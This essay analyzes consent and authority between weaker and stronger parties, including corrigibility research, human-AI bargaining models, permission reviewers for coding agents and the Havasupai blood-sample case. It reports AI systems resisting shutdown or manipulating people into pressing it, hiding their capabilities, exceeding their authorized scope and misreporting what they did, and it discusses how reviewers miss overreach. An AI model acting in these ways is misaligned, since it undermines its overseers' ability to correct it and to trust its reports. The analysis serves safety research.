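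Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to defer to her, and that an assistant can always defer without loss to a user who knows everything it knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, telling the user more can make it best for the assistant to defer less often, and so can letting the assistant send her a short message. But if the assistant could tell her everything it had observed, it could again always defer without loss. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it is less useful when the stronger party can't express what it has observed in concepts the weaker party has. Garber and colleagues also assume that deferring carries no penalty and that the two parties interact only once.

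### Obedience that does not depend on being right

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) want a machine to do more than obey when it trusts the person's judgment. They call a machine corrigible if it at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other machines.

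According to one argument, uncertainty about goals isn't enough to make a machine accept being turned off. Suppose designers tell a machine to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, planning to object if it does something alarming. The machine might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them. It is unsure how to reach its goal but has no doubt that the goal is right.

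Rewarding the machine for shutting down also creates problems. Suppose it expects 10 points from finishing its work. If it gets only 2 for shutting down when someone presses a button, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it gets 15, it has a reason to make someone press it, perhaps by doing something frightening. If it gets exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Penalties for deception work poorly too, because they give the machine a reason to find ways of misleading people that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. None of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements.

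In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi claimed the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game. Nayebi gives the machine five values, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding changes that close off future options, and doing its job well. Each value is weighted heavily enough that the ones below can't override it.

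Suppose the programmer's agent gets 100 points for waiting and loses 100 for acting without her. It would then always wait, however often she was wrong, because the 1.5 points it expects to gain by going ahead when it is 95 percent sure are too few to change its choice. Nayebi extends the result to machines that act over many steps and create other machines, and to machines that have learned the five values imperfectly. In the single-step case, the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of a violation rises in proportion to the errors in what the machine has learned and in how it plans.

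Nayebi proves that an obedient machine that satisfies these conditions can still do harm on average, and that a machine can do good on average without satisfying them. To show that this design benefits people, Nayebi must assume that they refuse any plan that looks worse than shutting down, given what they know, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average. So W's judgment still affects how good the outcome is, even though S now obeys regardless of it.

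The truthfulness requirement may also be too weak. It tests only whether each statement is true, so an agent could choose the true statements most likely to get a yes and still wait for the programmer's answer, as required. There is also no general method for deciding whether a hacked machine will ever become disobedient, although Nayebi shows that people can check this over a limited number of steps.

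### Evidence and permission

Two agents might both stop when the programmer says no, but for different reasons. The agent in the off-switch game treats her refusal as information, and gives it more weight the more often she is correct. An agent that treats refusing as her right stops because it still lacks the permission it asked for. Both stop while she is the better judge, but once she isn't, the first agent may go ahead despite her refusal while the second still stops.

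Suppose again that she refuses 230 of 1,000 plans, 190 of them by mistake. The first agent goes ahead with all 230 and the second with none. Obeying her loses 1,900 points from the good plans and avoids losing 400 from the bad ones, for a net loss of 1,500. Someone who cares only about results will want to know what justifies obeying her.

One reason for the agent to obey is that the database belongs to the programmer's company, so even a mistaken refusal leaves the agent without permission. If the programmer wrongly rejects a good plan, the company loses the plan's benefits but keeps control of its database.

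Another justification for obeying is that it can produce better results. The 95 percent figure is the agent's own estimate and could be wrong. If only 60 percent of the plans are good, acting on all of them is worth 2 points per plan, while obeying her is worth 4. An agent that obeys only when it calculates that obeying is better will overrule her when its calculations are wrong, which is when she most needs to be able to stop it.

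Neither argument shows that every refusal must be final. The toddler in the car has no right to stop it on the motorway, but his parents could have the switch instead of leaving the decision to the car. Similarly, if the programmer's judgment is too poor, her company can give her authority to someone else.

### Depending on the stronger party's goodwill

Suppose an agent obeys a person's every refusal for a year because it is only 60 percent sure of its plans. Then it improves, becomes 95 percent sure, and begins to overrule her. Her judgment is as good as before, and nobody has told her that anything has changed. She could therefore refuse plans only as long as the agent found her refusals useful.

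For Pettit, the problem began in the first year, because the agent's uncontrolled power to overrule the programmer already made her dependent on its goodwill. According to Rost, Pettit holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over those who exercise its power.

A capable party is not a dominator if others can control its power. A surgeon is physically able to operate on a patient who has refused, but colleagues, hospital managers and courts can stop or punish her, and the patient can complain to them without knowing any surgery. The same test applies to a corrigible machine. If it could drop its commitment to obey whenever it had a good enough reason, the programmer would still depend on its goodwill. Nayebi's design reduces this dependence by discouraging the machine from changing its own values. But if only the company that built the machine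 can inspect or change those values, the programmer now depends on the company.

Rost treats corrigibility as the technical counterpart of a constitutional limit, since a corrigible official accepts that others may narrow or revoke its powers. Besides a working off switch, he requires that identifiable human institutions have the authority to use it and that using it not require abilities they lack.

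### What people can withhold

A weaker party may also be able to penalize a stronger one for ignoring its refusals. Workers can strike, and customers can take their business elsewhere. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines how long the ability to impose such penalties could protect people against an AI that doesn't care about them.

In Mohseni's model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources, and people have two sources of leverage. The AI may need what they supply, such as labor and chips, and they may be able to harm it if bargaining fails. If the AI doesn't care about people, they can stay as well off as they were before AI only if their combined leverage exceeds the share of resources they need for that. Suppose they need 20 percent. If the AI would lose 10 percent of its output without their help, and they could destroy another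 5 percent in a conflict, their leverage totals 15 percent, which is less than they need.

Mohseni also asks when people would halt the development of a more capable and independent AI. They would do so if they expected the next bargain to leave them worse off than the current one. This can be a loss for both sides, because there may be a later division that both would prefer, but the AI can't credibly promise to honor it once it is stronger. When the AI no longer needs people and has almost all of the bargaining power, they let development continue only if

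α ≥ κ / (κ + u′).

Here α is the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, and κ is what the AI gains for its own goal from one more unit of resources. People would gain u′ from that unit if they already had a share as good for them as the AI halting. If u′ is 1, α must be at least 0.9 when κ is 9, and at least 0.99 when κ is 99. These numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's gains, so the trend matters more than the values.

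The condition describes when people would want to refuse, and the model assumes that they can. It doesn't show that a more capable AI would comply. A more relevant result is that, if people value being able to correct the AI as well as having resources, an AI with almost all of the bargaining power leaves them that ability only if it cares about them enough. It has to care more if their corrections are more likely to succeed.

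Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that as an AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people and the losses people can impose on it shrink relative to what it produces. Either assumption could fail, for example if people keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do. The claim that the AI must eventually care about people almost perfectly also requires its demand for resources to grow without limit relative to theirs.

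People also have to know when to refuse. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that cares about them may have a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni therefore advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

### Protection by institutions or design

Weak people rarely rely on bargaining alone to protect themselves. A bank could easily outspend a customer in a dispute over an unauthorized payment, but she can still get her money back because the law gives her a claim and a court can enforce it. An AI might likewise obey refusals because institutions make it do so.

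Mohseni answers that institutions work by making those who disobey lose something, so they protect people only while those losses are large compared with what the AI can gain. If a law still binds the AI after that, either another AI must enforce it, in which case that AI's attitude to people matters, or the first AI must have an internal constraint, which Mohseni regards as a form of alignment.

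This is fair, but an internal constraint doesn't have to be concern for human welfare. The weight α in Mohseni's formula measures how much the AI cares about human welfare. Nayebi's machine waits for approval because waiting ranks above its other values, and it would do so even if it gave human welfare little weight. So the formula doesn't show that a machine must care about people almost perfectly before it will respect a refusal. Nayebi's theorems don't show whether engineers can reliably build such a constraint into a very capable system, because they assume a machine that already has roughly the right values.

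External controls can add some protection. The programmer's company could keep the password to the live database on a separate machine and release it only when she approves a plan. The agent's opinion of her judgment would then matter much less. But Soares and colleagues warn against relying on restraints to contain a machine that is trying to get past them, since one smarter than its designers may find a way they missed. The agent might also persuade the programmer to approve the plan. External controls are more useful on an agent already disposed to obey, because they then have to catch only occasional failures.

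Either kind of protection depends on when it is set up. Mohseni argues that a device for committing an AI to future terms is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage, because later they would have to negotiate it with a stronger party.

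## Limited mandates, withdrawal and representatives

A weaker party that can't rely on the stronger party's goodwill can still limit what it permits. Instead of accepting or rejecting her agent's whole twenty-step plan, the programmer can let it carry out the first five steps, on a copy of the database, until Friday. An authorization's mandate is the set of acts it covers, along with their limits and duration. A smaller mandate usually takes less understanding to grant, because fewer things can happen under it.

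Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose small mandates for robots. Each permit would cover one robot, one type of task and one site, so a robot permitted to deliver meals in one care home could not deliver them in another. If a resident asked it for her insulin, it should refuse and tell a nurse. Permits would start as provisional. In their care home example, the robot earns a full permit after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than one intervention per 400 hours. A minor injury would automatically suspend the permit, and a serious one would revoke it.

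Eide and Holt, whose company promotes this standard, present the thresholds as unvalidated proposals. The thresholds are also less strict than they look. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs them twice as often as the limit allows would still need at most one in 400 hours about 41 percent of the time.

### Why a first stage needs less foresight

Suppose the mill owner would gain 10 if the new flow is as good as the system claims and lose 30 if it isn't. If she has to accept it permanently, it is worth accepting only if she is more than 75 percent sure it is good. She could instead permit it only from April to September, before winter floods can wash away her gravel bank. If the trial goes badly, she loses only 2 and the river goes back to what it was.

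The confidence she needs then depends on how likely the trial is to reveal a bad plan. If that probability is d, her average loss from a bad plan is L = 2d + 30(1 − d), and she should agree when her confidence in the plan exceeds L / (10 + L).

| Chance that the trial reveals a bad plan | Confidence she needs before agreeing |
|---|---|
| 0% (no better than accepting it permanently) | 75% |
| 50% | 62% |
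| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 17% |

She can agree to the trial without knowing more about rivers, as long as she can recognize a bad result and stop the trial. By August she will know about the pool, but she will learn almost nothing about fifty-year floods. If those are her main worry, her case is close to the top row of the table.

Withdrawal works similarly for acts that continue over time. *The ménage à trois of healthcare* lists being able to withdraw at any time during care as a feature of valid consent. That right is more useful in some treatments than in others, since a patient can stop a course of twelve radiation sessions after the fifth but can't stop an operation while she is unconscious.

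Stages can also work against the weaker party. S could divide a plan so that each stage looks harmless, but by the last one W would lose too much by refusing. Rost's legislators might give away their power in a similar way, one sensible vote at a time. Before agreeing to the first stage, W should ask which later stages S expects and what W would lose by stopping before each of them.

### The Havasupai blood samples

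The Havasupai are a small tribe who live deep in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Diabetes was very common among them. Some had lost limbs to it, and many had to leave the canyon for dialysis. In 1989, the tribe agreed to let researchers from Arizona State University draw blood and look for the cause (Doody, *The Havasupai Tribe’s Search for Justice in Diabetes Research Case*, 2010). Members began giving samples in 1990, hoping they would provide genetic clues (Turtle Talk, *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement*, 2010). A paper published in 1991 reported no genetic reason for the disease, and the tribe thought the research was over.

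For more than a decade, university scientists and graduate students used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migrations of the tribe's ancestors. About two dozen papers came from work the tribe had not approved. Usborne's *An Indian tribe has settled a claim their DNA was misused* reports that Carletta Tilousi, a tribal council member who had given blood herself, discovered this in 2003.

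The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes all three subjects as highly taboo in Havasupai culture. Members felt that the work on schizophrenia and inbreeding reflected badly on the tribe. The work on migration contradicted the tribe's teaching that it originated in the Grand Canyon. One student's thesis used the samples to argue that the Havasupai's ancestors had come from Asia across the Bering Strait. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* explains that the tribe's sovereignty and its claim to be the canyon's guardians rest on its own account of its origins.

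The tribe banished university employees from the reservation and sued in 2004. Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities* lists the tribe's complaints, including a lack of informed consent, unapproved use of data and breaches of medical confidentiality. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that on April 20, 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, or about $17,000 each. It also agreed to return the samples and to help the tribe obtain a clinic and a high school. Therese Markow, the researcher who collected the blood, denied wrongdoing and told the New York Times that she had been doing good science.

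Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent was valid. *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* (Couzin-Frankel, 2010) reports that some members had signed forms allowing broad study of their blood, which gave the university an argument that it was. But people consent to an act as they understand it, and these members seem to have thought they were agreeing to diabetes research.

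The migration study needed no new blood and carried no medical risk, so a researcher listing its dangers might have found none. The harm came from what the canyon means to the Havasupai. A limit on scope could have protected them even if nobody had foreseen this, since "diabetes only" rules out a migration study regardless of why someone might object to it. An expiry date would have helped too. If the permission had ended with the 1991 paper, the researchers would have had to ask again. A right to withdraw would have helped much less, because members couldn't withdraw from studies they had never heard of, and returning the blood in 2010 did not unpublish the papers.

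### Broad and dynamic consent

Mello and Wolf observe that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for future studies, some of which may be unrelated to the first. Biobanks have tried two main approaches, broad consent and dynamic consent. A donor who gives broad consent agrees once to a wide range of future research, usually on the understanding that a committee will oversee it. UK Biobank recruited about half a million people this way between 2006 and 2010. Dynamic consent lets donors use a website or an app to see proposed studies, accept or refuse them, and change their minds later.

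Broad consent takes little of the donor's time and keeps nearly all the samples in use. The donor understands a policy, which is that strangers will study her blood and a committee will block certain uses of it. That may be enough for valid consent on the less demanding accounts. But the policy protects her only against uses the committee would object to, and a committee of doctors might have seen nothing wrong with a study of migration. Under dynamic consent, Tilousi would have seen the proposal herself and could have told the researchers what was wrong with it.

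However, dynamic consent works only for donors who keep answering. If a biobank runs a hundred studies a year, many donors will probably stop opening its messages. The biobank must then either leave their samples out, which could bias its results, or treat their silence as permission they haven't given. For most donors, it seems better to combine one broad agreement for medical research with a fresh request for sensitive subjects. Someone still has to identify those subjects, and in the Havasupai case the tribe itself would have had to do it.

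Neither approach solves the problem that a study of ancestry concerns everyone in the tribe, including people who gave no blood. Withdrawal is also incomplete under both, because a biobank can destroy a donor's sample but can't remove her data from finished research. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* describes a similar difficulty with personal data in AI systems, and proposes that people's permissions change as those systems become more capable.

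### What an agent may assume

No list of limits can cover every case, so the stronger party will have to interpret what it has permission to do. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a rule for this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that an agent has actual authority if, when acting, they reasonably believe the principal wants them to act that way, given what the principal has conveyed to them. That authority includes acts necessary or incidental to the job.

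Suppose the programmer tells a human contractor to delete every invoice from before 2015. He may delete one from 2012 even if she would privately have liked to keep it. But if he notices that this invoice is evidence in a lawsuit she mentioned last week, he can no longer reasonably believe that she wants it deleted, so he loses the authority to delete it even though her instruction hasn't changed.

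This rule suits unequal parties rather well. A party that understands more may have less authority than one that understands less under the same instruction, because it can see more reasons W would object. An AI agent that predicts the programmer would refuse a step can't claim that she authorized it. But the agent's belief has to rest on what she has conveyed, so it can't give itself new powers by predicting that she would be pleased with the result.

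The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the rule applies to AI agents only by analogy. But developers are building similar rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that checks many of Claude's actions before they run and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The reviewer's rules would now block that deletion.

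Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority, and it missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, such as an earlier approval of a similar command, as permission for the action.

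OpenAI has had trouble with scope as well. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the company dropped its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. In internal tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI calls this a problem of "scope authorization". The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

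In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. She is right that an agent that asked before opening every file would be useless. But exceeding scope is worse for the user, because the agent does something nobody permitted, whereas the user can tell a lazy agent to carry on. If the agent also misreports what it did, the user, like the Havasupai before 2003, has a right to withdraw but sees no reason to use it.

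### Approvals that go stale

An agent may act long after the principal approved, and the facts may have changed by then. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that keeps checking whether an approval still holds. The user sets a ceiling on what an agent may do. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority at any moment depends on whether good evidence still supports letting it act. Suppose tests showed that a trading agent performs well in calm markets, and then the market crashes. The evidence no longer applies, so the software might lower the agent's limits, require a person's approval for each trade, or allow it only to make recommendations. The software can later restore the agent's authority, up to the ceiling.

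Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. Suppose an order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. Before the order is sent, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, which creates version 42. A checkpoint just before the broker then rejects the order because it was approved under version 41.

Authority can also lapse when the agent changes. An agent that rewrites its instructions or runs on a new model may keep its name and passwords, but Shajari doesn't presume that it keeps its authority. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation by one surgeon hasn't agreed to the same operation by another surgeon using the first one's badge.

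Shajari tested the software only on simulated trades and doesn't claim that it prevents harm in general. The software also works only if someone has specified which facts an approval depends on. Some are obvious, such as whether the market has crashed. But if the new flow depends on a pattern that the mill owner has no concept for, she can't specify it, and the river system would have to tell her when the pattern stops holding.

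### Too many requests

Narrow mandates that expire quickly burden the weaker party with more requests. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. During each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

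Anthropic was again defending its own product change, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a programmer protecting her company's invoices might do better. But the fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the long-standing research finding that people notice security warnings less the more often they see them.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in surveys like this. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

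Reading a request carefully may not reveal everything it permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but whoever approves it permits whatever commands the file contains.

A reflexive click may not be consent. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) analyzes consent between people and software agents, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper lists full or adequate attention among the criteria for valid consent. By that standard, most of the testers who let the dangerous command through probably hadn't consented to it. But a programmer who clicks without reading knows she is permitting something, so perhaps, like Cameron with the surprise, she permits only the usual sort of thing.

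One remedy is to let users write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide case by case, and they then approved most of the overreach.

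Another remedy is to ask for approval less often and for larger pieces of work. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because they can see from a plan what the commands are for. So a mandate can be divided too finely. Three stages whose results the programmer can judge may protect her better than two hundred permission prompts.

People may also rely more on withdrawal as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupted it more often. This is sensible when they can undo the agent's actions and it works slowly enough for them to intervene. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show whether an action is reversible and let users reject a whole approach as well as a single command. Otherwise, an agent blocked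 from deleting a file one way may try another.

### Consent to something that will change

Some AI systems can later change how they work in ways that nobody can know when a customer accepts them. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) calls this the problem of radical ignorance and concludes that informed consent to such systems is impossible. But people face radical ignorance elsewhere and still seem able to consent. The paper explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed, as long as certain institutional conditions protect people's autonomy. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025) discusses Villiger's similar view that patients can validly consent to treatments that may transform them.

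Clinical trials suggest what the conditions might be. Nobody could tell Miguel about the vaccine's undiscovered risks. But a committee had reviewed the trial, his doctor had to tell him about important new findings, he could leave the trial, and a court or licensing board could penalize the doctor if she broke the rules. These protections restricted what other people could do even though he didn't know all the risks. The table compares them with what a customer of an AI service can usually expect.

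| Condition | Clinical trial | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Review of important changes | An ethics committee | Usually the company's own staff |
| News of relevant facts | Researchers must tell participants | Often a notice that few people read |
| Exit | Participants can leave at any time | Customers can cancel, but may not get their data back out of the system |
| Penalties | Courts, regulators and licensing boards | Courts and regulators, if someone can prove what the system did |

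So the conditions hold only partly for AI. For example, OpenAI's own staff decided that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Sometimes people cannot withdraw at all. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* points out that if a government uses AI in policing or welfare and keeps no alternative running, people's consent means nothing in practice.

The same paper describes Pickering's "trust-based consent", in which the trusted party has to keep showing that it deserves trust. This suits a system that keeps changing better than a one-time agreement does. But an AI that is good at persuading people may also be good at seeming trustworthy when it isn't, so someone other than the customer would have to check.

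### Help with deciding

People who can't make a decision alone can sometimes make it with help. Article 12 of the 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to give them access to any support they may need to exercise it. Safeguards must ensure respect for the person's will and preferences, prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence, and include regular review by an independent body.

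A guardian decides for someone, while a supporter helps the person decide. Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability has to choose between two apartments. Her brother visits both with her, points out that one is near her friends and the other has a garden, and explains in plain words what the leases require. She relies on his reading of the leases, but she decides for herself whether being near her friends matters more than having a garden.

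Institutions can underestimate what people are able to decide. In *Consent-as-Method*, Long recalls a review board administrator asking whether they knew that not all autistic people can consent to research. Not everyone in the general population can either, and a diagnosis doesn't show who can.

In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention told governments to replace guardianship entirely with support. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee thinks others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. When Australia ratified the convention, however, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow others to decide for a person as a last resort. For someone who has never been able to express a preference, there may be little to interpret, in which case the committee's approach faces the same difficulty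 as Conitzer's Council for ants.

Support appeals to W because W keeps the final say while someone else supplies the missing ability. The programmer could ask a more experienced engineer to go through the plan with her, or the mill owner could hire a hydrologist. But these helpers could also steer them, as the babysitter steers the child, so Article 12's safeguard against undue influence is very important.

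### Who judges the representative

If S is far more capable than W, any helper who can judge S's plans for her may have to be far more capable than W too. W then needs some way to tell whether the helper is any good. If she hires a second helper to check the first, she has the same problem with the second.

People can often judge a representative without being able to judge a plan, contrary to the assumption behind this regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that informed consent gives one non-expert a veto over some interventions even when many expert physicians disagree. Even if she can't read a scan, a patient with that veto can ask a second surgeon for advice and find out who pays him, how his earlier patients did and whether he admits when he is unsure.

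Claude Code's users already have a representative of sorts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which Claude makes permission decisions on the user's behalf. Users can't check every decision without defeating the setting's purpose, but testers can plant dangerous commands and see which ones are blocked. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the planted commands and the testers blocked 143. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, only six more than the reviewer blocked alone.

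The people who planted these commands knew they were dangerous. As with the programmer's twenty old plans, the test can't cover dangers that nobody has recognized.

W also needs to know whose interests the representative serves. Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewer, which creates something of a conflict of interest. The company has a good reason to make the reviewer strict, since customers may leave if the agent destroys their work, but they may also leave if it interrupts them too often. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also worked with an outside firm, Apollo Research, which attacked the reviewer with fake dangerous actions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

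A representative can have a limited mandate too. The programmer could let hers refuse plans but not approve them, so that a plan goes ahead only if both agree. A bad representative would then block some good plans, but couldn't permit anything she had refused. She could also use it for only one kind of plan and dismiss it whenever she liked. Giving the representative a veto works less well in an emergency, when a mistaken refusal could be as harmful as a mistaken approval.

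A British Columbia law deals with the regress directly. It lets an adult appoint a representative for certain decisions even if she can't make a contract or manage her own affairs. Whether she can make the appointment depends partly on whether she can express approval or disapproval of people, knows that the representative may make choices that affect her, and trusts the representative. She doesn't have to be able to assess the representative's decisions. She can name a monitor to check that the representative is doing their duty, and in some cases she must.

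A person's trust is decent evidence that a brother she has known for thirty years is trustworthy, but much weaker evidence that an AI system is, because the system could learn in an afternoon what makes her trust someone. A monitor might notice if the system spent her money on itself, but not if it gave her subtly bad advice about a plan that neither she nor the monitor could understand.

If the mill owner can't judge the river system or the AI she hires to check it, hiring a third AI won't help unless she can judge that one. She could still limit any agreement between the river system and her AI to a summer's trial, and look at her pool in August.
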